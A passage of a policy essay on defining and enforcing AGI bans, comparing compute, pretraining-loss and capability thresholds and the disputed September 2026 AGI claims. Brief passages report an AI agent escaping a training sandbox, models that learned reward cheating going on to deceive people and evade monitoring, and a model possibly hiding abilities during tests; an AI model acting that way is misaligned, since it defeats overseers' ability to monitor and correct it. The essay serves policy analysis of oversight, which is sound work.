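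The loss from a breakdown may also shrink as AI improves, because a state close to a decisive lead has less to fear from the end of the agreement. Suppose the loss is 28 at 50, 14 at 70 and 9 at 90. The expected loss is a little over 9 at the first two points and exactly 9 at the third, so the state never stops. A clear line at either 50 or 70 would have stopped it. The critics are right about this case, because by the time everyone agrees that the state has built AGI, it no longer cares enough about the agreement to stop.

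### When observers weigh the definitions differently

The example also assumes that everyone gives the three definitions equal weight, which critics have most reason to reject. Suppose state A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival B will act on the loosest definition, 20 per cent on the middle one and 70 per cent on the strictest. With *c* at 40, A expects to lose 4 by going past 50 and 12 by going past 70, so it plans to stop at 70. But B actually has a 70 per cent chance of acting on the loosest definition. A's real expected loss from going past 50 is therefore 28, and the agreement will probably collapse over a step that A thought carried little risk.

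The agreement has broken down even though neither state cheated by its own definition of AGI and both had much to lose. The prospect of those losses would have preserved it if A had known how B would react. A needs to know which definition B will act on, but doesn't have to share it. The two governments could learn a good deal by discussing real borderline systems, although B would be tempted to say that it would act on the loosest definition even if it wouldn't.

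An agreement with many members has the further problem that they must agree on when to enforce it. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models the defence of citizens' rights against their rulers as a coordination problem. Limits on a ruler last only if it is in the ruler's interest to respect them, and citizens acting separately find it hard to agree on when to resist. Allies policing an AGI treaty would face a similar difficulty. Suppose three allies must all agree before they punish a crossing, and each independently recognises it with the chances in the table. The chance that all three agree is 1 in 27 at 50 and 8 in 27 at 70. With *c* at 40, the state now stops at 70 instead of 50. With *c* at 20, it stops at 90 instead of 70.

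If any one ally could trigger the punishment, the chance of it at 50 would be 19 in 27, and a state facing a penalty of 20 would stop there. Its punishment would depend on whichever ally used the loosest definition. Real allies talk to each other, so their judgments aren't independent, and the true figures would probably lie between these extremes.

The definitions may also change. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, *A Definition of AGI* describes the term as a "constantly moving goalpost". Suppose people replace each definition with a harder one soon after AI meets it, so that a system never meets more than one of the three in use. The chance of punishment then never rises above one third, and the state never stops unless it would lose more than 30 from breakdown. A government could keep building indefinitely,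 always a little short of AGI. The parties could prevent this by writing a fixed list of definitions into the treaty, even if they could not agree on a single one, and forbidding any system that met any of them. That would put the line at 50. It would be hard to get a state to sign, however, because the loosest definitions may already cover its products.

### Benson-Tilsen and Hernández

Some writers doubt that a vague definition would make an AGI ban unworkable, since courts apply vague words to people every day. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked how a government could outlaw research aimed at AI more capable in general than humanity, rather than merely slow AI down. He saw that "AGI" and "trying to write an AGI" were hard to define, but wondered how much that mattered. Murder law already depends on what the killer intended and believed, which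 nobody can observe directly.

He also thought a ban could work without being fully enforceable. Researchers generally want to publish their ideas and do work their society considers good or at least harmless, so making AGI research illegal would slow it down even if people could evade the law. Benson-Tilsen, who says he knows almost nothing about policy, also noted that a developer could try to get around a ban by claiming to build a scientific tool that was good at thinking and bad at acting. A ban would have to cover such tools as well.

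In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernández replied that ordinary law can use fuzzy terms because society can absorb the errors. If a court wrongly convicts somebody of murder instead of manslaughter, the result is tragic but civilisation survives, whereas an error over AGI might leave nobody to correct it.

Hernández's second argument is about penalties. People avoid coming close to breaking criminal law partly because they might go to prison. But she expects an AGI ban to follow the model of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems but not from developing them, and relies mainly on fines. A company could then formally comply while working toward the forbidden system. She compares this to multinationals that keep their tax arrangements just within the law and, by her guess, get away with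 about 80 per cent of what the law was meant to prevent.

She concludes that a ban has to name measurable precursors, the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. Her illustrative examples include replicating without human help, acquiring resources at scale, and systematic deception. Developers would be strictly liable for building a system with such abilities, whatever they had intended.

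Hernández mainly criticizes bans that define what they forbid by its result, for example any AI that could lead to human extinction. Such a rule cannot apply until it is too late. Definitions based on human ability avoid this objection, because developers can at least test a system before they release it, but her point about errors still applies to them.

### The replies to Hernández

Benson-Tilsen himself welcomed Hernández's post and hoped somebody would pay lawyers and AI safety researchers to draft a workable ban together. She told him she agreed with his ideas. Another reader doubted that most proposals define AGI by outcome, because the proposals familiar to that reader set limits on computing power or chips. Hernández conceded that her claim had been too broad and said she had meant campaigners' language more than that of detailed proposals.

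Hernández's tax example arguably supports the other side, since companies can stop just inside a limit only if they know exactly where it is. A reader working in Tokyo told her that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some lines ambiguous and punishes companies that violate the spirit of the rules. The authority publishes answers to companies' questions, but these don't protect anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith. She could not see this working in Europe without strict liability, and worried that companies would move dangerous projects to countries with laxer rules. A treaty between great powers would also have no such authority to enforce it.

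Other readers argued about the US federal ban on assault weapons. One pointed out that campaigners had used a simple name while the statute listed particular models and features, including magazines holding more than ten rounds, so "AGI ban" could also be a slogan for a precise text. A second reader objected to the list because many of its features concerned how a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. This reader wanted the leaders of the United States and China to become frightened enough of superintelligence to forbid anything that might produce it, including methods no list had foreseen. Hernández answered that companies have lawyers whose job is to find a way around whatever governments sign.

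AI researchers have noticed the same trouble with precise lines. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, who were divided on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a drastic response. Even supporters saw difficulties. One participant, at a nonprofit, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Another, formerly at a leading AI company, described red lines as the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy one. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their own research, which would give governments more information without requiring anyone to define the forbidden system.

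Hernández's nuclear precedents are less clear-cut than she suggests. She cites 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as thresholds in nuclear treaties. International inspectors use those quantities to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect, and a state may lawfully hold far more under inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but leaves that term as undefined as "AGI", and the precision comes from the inspection rules. This works partly because governments rarely disagree about whether an object is a nuclear weapon, which brings the argument back to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about explosions.

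Her argument about errors is sound, but it is more about where to set the limit than how to word it. If a missed crossing would be catastrophic and a needless halt merely expensive, the parties should ban systems well below the dangerous level. A precise limit in the wrong place would be as fatal as a vague one. One reader suggested starting with a definition that is deliberately too broad and narrowing it as knowledge improves.

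The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have its parties give up superintelligence and also activities that "materially advance" toward it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. That leaves a margin for error, but two governments could dispute the word "materially" as easily as "AGI". A commenter on Hernández's site proposed numerical limits instead, which would ban training any model that had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside it), used more than 10^25 operations in training, or was expected by its developers to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored about 86 per cent in 2023. The commenter admitted that the limits might be far too strict, or too lax if better methods let people train superintelligence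 on a desktop computer.

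## The case for limits on measured quantities instead

The commenter's three limits are easier to check than "AGI". Two experts with a developer's records would count the same parameters and training operations, and they could run the MMLU test themselves. Supporters of measured limits want the binding part of a treaty to consist of such numbers, each a proxy for the capability people fear. A government accused of a breach could then no longer clear itself by picking a convenient definition. "AGI" and "superintelligence" could still appear in the preamble, where states explain why they are signing.

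States have agreed to numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. For AI, the usual proposal is to limit training compute, because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

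### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposed compute treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published in 2025. MIRI treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. It wants to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, but none of the treaty's limits depends on anyone deciding that AGI has arrived.

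The treaty's definitions appear on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond people in mental ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition. On its own, the definition would also have the fault that Hernández found in bans defined by their outcome.

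MIRI avoids this problem by having the treaty's parties presume that any developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation from the treaty's agency is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors need to establish only how much training took place and whether the agency had approved it. The developer cannot defend itself by claiming another purpose, such as building a better translation program. Inspectors therefore don't have to carry out the inquiry into hidden intentions that Benson-Tilsen's comparison with murder law would require.

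These are the limits themselves, with amounts of training in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |

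Post-training is any training after the first stage, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. An H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training compute. Sixteen H100s running without a break perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a group of chips just small enough to escape the rules would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, two and a half months to reach 10^23, and two years to reach 10^24. A hidden group of that size could pass the monitoring limit fairly soon, but it would take so long to reach the prohibited scale that intelligence services might well find it first. Sixteen is also twice the number of chips that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book.

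MIRI anticipated some obvious ways to cheat on the count. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so *If Anyone Builds It* counts either the operations performed or their equivalent at standard 16-bit precision, whichever is larger. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so a company could continue training one of its old models only up to 10^23 operations, not 10^24.

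The prohibited scale is below what companies had already reached. The MIRI draft cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. MIRI wants this margin because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. It also wants to act before a dangerous model exists. After that, governments would have to control how people run the model as well as how they train new ones, which would need more invasive inspection.

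Compute suits this purpose better than any test of capability. The total used rises steadily during a training run, so an inspector could halt the run at 90 per cent of the limit. Testers can't judge whether a system is AGI until it exists.

A compute limit alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence. It proposes checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, reasoning that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

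The plan's research ban reintroduces the vagueness that numerical limits were meant to remove. Two governments can agree on whether a run used 10^24 operations and still disagree about whether a paper on more efficient training, or on better AI for self-driving cars, helps bring about superintelligence. MIRI tries to narrow the ban and explicitly exempts safe AI for particular applications. But in the long run the treaty would have to depend mostly on the research ban, which is its vaguer half.

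### A threshold that brings in auditors

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024, would use its compute threshold differently, to trigger audits. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would stop training potentially dangerous AI if it came too close to escaping human control. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten developed the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Above the threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

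Under MIRI's treaty, a run of 2 × 10^24 operations is a breach, whatever it produces. Under Barten's, a run above the threshold triggers an examination, which most runs might pass. A threshold set too low therefore does less harm under Barten's treaty, because harmless projects face some extra paperwork but can continue. If the threshold is too high, dangerous projects escape Barten's auditors just as they would escape MIRI's ban.

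Somebody still has to judge what counts as an unacceptable risk or as too close to a loss of control. A Chinese institute and an American one could disagree about this as readily as they could about AGI. The compute threshold helps by determining which systems they have to discuss, so neither government could claim that the other had no legitimate interest in its system. But it doesn't determine what the institutes should conclude about those systems.

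MIRI's limits would work better between governments that do not trust each other's judgement, but Barten's treaty would be easier to sign because companies would have to give up much less.

### How compute limits age

A compute limit caps an input that developers use more efficiently every year. MIRI uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. Ho and colleagues' later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At the later rate, after two years developers could stay under an unchanged cap and reach capabilities that would have required about 36 times as much compute when it was set.

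The next table applies both rates to MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. It shows how many operations a developer would have needed at signing to build what 10^24 operations can build later.

| Years after signing | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

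Aguirre's cap is 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's, although he counts all the computation behind a system's output. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, MIRI's limit would within four years allow what Aguirre's allows at signing. At a threefold annual rate, this would take between six and seven years.

To hold capability constant, the parties would have to keep lowering the limits. After two years at the sixfold rate, the 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22, and the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from sixteen H100s to less than half of one. MIRI acknowledges that if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. It doubts that anyone could monitor them and thinks it would be wrong to try. Its research ban is meant to stop the trend.

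Averages also hide sudden jumps. MIRI quotes an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. A comparable invention could make a safe limit unsafe with little warning. MIRI also worries about entirely different ways of building AI that need far less computing power.

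Anthropic's recent releases suggest that compute is already a poor guide to which models are the most capable. According to 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, and in many cases far less. The models below that figure included some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's models need.

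If outsiders who follow the industry overestimate how much computing power one of its best-known companies uses, a rival government cannot rely on published guesses to check compliance with a treaty. It would need the access to chips that MIRI asks for.

### Two governments, two numbers

Numerical thresholds can also differ between jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses 10^26 for its safety duties, along with other conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be above the European threshold and below the Korean one. Some of the frontier Claude models that McCandlish described probably fall between the two, so the Korean duties might not apply to the most capable systems on the market.

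The disagreement between the Korean and European compute triggers is easier to manage than one over the definition of AGI. The triggers differ by a factor of ten, and any model over the Korean number is also over the European one. Negotiators could settle on either figure or one in between, whereas two definitions of AGI based on different abilities have no midpoint. Each state may still press for the number that spares its own companies. A country whose developers are behind in chips but good at efficient training, for example, will prefer a high compute limit.

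The European trigger also resembles MIRI's presumption, with the large difference that it allows exceptions. A company can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the trigger is supposed to indicate, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the trigger. The Commission can do this because it has authority over companies that sell in Europe. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each exception would give the two governments another thing to argue about.

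Governments would also have to agree on which operations to count. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that a cap on AI companies' computing power should cover. They want a cap to slow AI progress substantially even if companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and they want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most projects. Counting everything an AI company does would easily meet both conditions, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can still use their remaining computing power for safety research and serving customers. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

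It is sensible for a treaty to count doubtful cases toward its limits, whereas a government judging itself would read "AGI" narrowly to exclude them. Counting too much is burdensome, but it makes cheating harder to hide.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

In pretraining, a language model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. Reinforcement learning and other post-training come afterwards. To measure pretraining loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, often called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

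OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure. He thinks most of the techniques that make AI useful only harness an intelligence that comes from prediction. He published OpenAI's scores even though they showed competitors where the company stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

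These differences look tiny. If the scores use natural logarithms, as they usually do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, GPT-4 about 40 per cent, and the mathematical model about 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformation in a range that begins at around 50 per cent.

Under his proposal, companies would set "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it measures what pretraining achieved. A company that found a way to train twice as efficiently would reach the loss limit with half the operations, so the limit would still hold, whereas a limit on operations would be out of date.

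A limit on a measured quantity can still be reached quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, leaving governments very little time to agree on what should happen at 0.70.

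Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a useful but incomplete metric. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, and the set of unseen text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

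Yudkowsky's objection is the serious one for a treaty. A limit at 0.70 makes sense only if people have some idea what a model at 0.69 could do, and so far they have learned this only by building the model.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) summarizes their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman support perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

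They said that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not where it should be set, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the pause set it back competitively. The pause is some evidence that the company means what it says, but one company can stop its own work without an agreed number.

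A limit relative to people is also hard to express in terms of perplexity, because no point on the scale marks human performance. A score of 0.76, for example, doesn't correspond to an average adult or a top expert. Somebody would have to decide which score counts as human-level, or as a given distance above it, and that would restart the argument about AGI.

### Kaplan's reply

Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. His aim was to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

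Pretraining loss does not measure anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using a composite capability score that Anthropic calculates internally. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the scores, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a Chinese technology column by 极客慢生活, gives the losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
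| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Sonnet models show the same pattern, rising from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

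Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, differ little in loss. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A limit on loss set slightly below GPT-4's score would not have been reached during most of one of the fastest periods of progress so far.

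Kaplan's capability score is also a proxy. Benchmark scores can change with the testing software, and this one is Anthropic's private measure of a competitor's models. But these problems are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap between models with the same loss, and the gap matches what the public saw when reasoning models arrived. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is weaker evidence, because GPT-4.5 lacked o3's reasoning training and might have overtaken o3 with it. Its low loss may have been a fair sign of how capable a developer could have made it.

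Companies could also make their models look weaker on tests than they are. Kaplan thinks they could change training to raise a model's loss without weakening it, at almost no cost. For instance, a developer might omit from pretraining the kind of text that inspectors test on, then teach it later. This problem is serious because a ceiling rewards companies for scoring badly, unlike most performance measures, which encourage them to do their best.

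Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. A model trained on rewards learns whatever earns the reward, including cheating if the task allows it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, has said that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 reports that in Anthropic's research from November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. The limit could therefore make the remaining progress more dangerous. Companies might also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica reports from Anthropic's post, and would be ready to advance quickly once the limit rose.

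Two of Kaplan's objections to limits on loss do not apply to MIRI's limits on compute. MIRI counts reinforcement learning as training, so a company that moved work out of pretraining would still be using the same allowance of 10^24 operations, and could use at most 10^23 for post-training. Nor could it lower its count by training badly, because wasted operations still count. But as with a loss limit, nobody knows how much capability 10^23 operations of clever post-training might add.

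Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring might hide that ability when tested.

### Clarity and its cost

The further a proxy is from the dangers people fear, the easier it is to check. Inspectors can estimate training compute by counting chips and multiplying by running time, but the same amount of compute produces stronger systems every year. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but the developer measures it, and a treaty would need test text that neither side could have trained on. American companies would suspect a test written by Chinese inspectors of favouring Chinese models, and Chinese companies would have the same suspicion about an American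 test. Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they leave the most room for dispute over how to run them.

It is far easier to tell whether somebody has crossed a compute threshold than an AGI threshold. In the earlier worked example, a state could pass a threshold of 50 and face only a one-in-three chance that its rival would recognise the breach. With monitored chips, that chance could be close to one. A false accusation would also be easier to answer, since the accused state could open its records instead of arguing about the meaning of intelligence.

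But a rival has to be willing to punish a breach as well as able to detect it. A training run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations would exceed the limit in MIRI's treaty by 10 per cent, but it would probably produce a model no more dangerous than several already on sale, and everyone would know this. The United States might not abandon a treaty it valued, or impose sanctions on China, because of that run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspectors detect 95 per cent of small breaches, that the rival punishes one detected breach in four, and that punishment would lose the offending state 40. Its expected loss is 9.5, so it will continue if it gains 10 by doing so, as in the earlier example.

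The presumption in the MIRI draft partly addresses this. It treats a run even slightly over the limit as an attempt to build a superintelligence that could kill everyone, which makes the breach more serious than the number alone would. But a president would probably not act on the presumption if advisers knew it was false in that particular case. Enforcement would be easier if the parties also agreed on smaller penalties for small breaches, such as temporarily shutting down the data centre involved.

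The public might also care less about a technical limit. Many people signed a statement against superintelligence, but few of them would probably sign one against 10^24 operations. That alone makes the preamble important, because voters and later governments can read there why the limit should be kept after an election.

The parties would still need the vague term whenever they revised the number. MIRI expects them to adjust its thresholds through a council led by the United States and China. To decide whether 10^24 is still low enough, the council would have to ask what a system trained with 10^24 operations could now do, and how close that is to superintelligence. Each government could block a stricter limit by denying that the danger had grown, while better algorithms made the old limit less effective every month.

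A treaty could lower the limit automatically, say by a factor of three each year, unless both governments agreed to leave it alone. The state that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade its rival, and a stalemate over what counts as dangerous would tighten the limit instead of eroding it. Companies would resist this fiercely, since by 2025 they had already used more than 10^24 operations to train models.

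## Whether the definitions agree about a single AI system

A limit that tightened automatically would spare two governments some arguments about AGI. But a government that had signed a ban on AGI, or had to judge whether a numerical limit still prevented it, would still have to decide whether particular systems were AGI. The reaction to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, gives some idea of how that would go. Within a week, the company's president and the head of Nvidia had announced that AGI had arrived, while the organisation behind the best-known AGI test declined to do so.

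### Two announcements without a test

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, without telling them which definition to use.

He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, where he guessed that most people would draw the line at the previous model, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission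 concept or spiritual concept". He was free to be this vague because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer attached any rights to the word.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. It was his third such declaration, according to Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that nobody had said the company must stay that valuable. His September post did not mention this test. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until somebody does it.

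Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI. Huang did, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, examined both statements a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had named a definition, test or threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The society then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that a machine could count as intelligent if a person couldn't tell its conversation from a human's. The society had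 to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's test, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other dimensions of general intelligence.

### Definitions based on valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this, testers would have to decide whether physical jobs count and whether "most" refers to the number of kinds of work or to their value. Suppose a hypothetical economy has ten kinds of work, and seven of them, all done at a desk, earn 40 per cent of wages. A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at only those seven would meet the definition by number but not by value.

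OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has professionals compare an AI system's output with that of experienced people in 44 occupations. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives dozens of scores but none for GDPval. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, counted the absence of one of OpenAI's own economic benchmarks among the reasons to doubt how much Astra proves. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ran an economically weighted benchmark, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored lower on it than the model it replaced. Astra's score on long pieces of knowledge work rose by about as much as its score on that benchmark fell.

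Researchers at Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving AI models the researchers' own work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

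In November Epoch published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The updated Astra again averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for a first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

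This is the best evidence against the September claims, because it comes from whole pieces of work rather than questions with an answer key. It is also narrow. Epoch is a small research organisation whose standards are probably higher than the average employer's, and its staff both set the standard and did the grading. The charter doesn't say that AGI must beat demanding employers' best staff, so a government defending Astra could reasonably call the test too strict, and one accusing it could call it irrelevant to most of the economy.

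Other tests of valuable work give quite different numbers. In *GDPx*, the industry analysts Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test models on chip design, law, finance, cybersecurity and other fields where they expect AI to earn the most, and deliberately leave out government, property and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in Epoch's result. Neither score measures the share of valuable work that AI can do, but officials could quote whichever suited them.

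The most exact definition of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people start to work with AI.

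This definition is much easier to apply than the charter's because it says "every" instead of "most". One occupation in which AI falls short is enough to show that a system isn't AGI, and Epoch's researchers work in such an occupation. Under the charter, the same result doesn't rule out AGI, because AI might still outperform people in most other jobs. A strict definition can be clearer, but it applies very late.

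The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 per cent. If it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Combining the experts' medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

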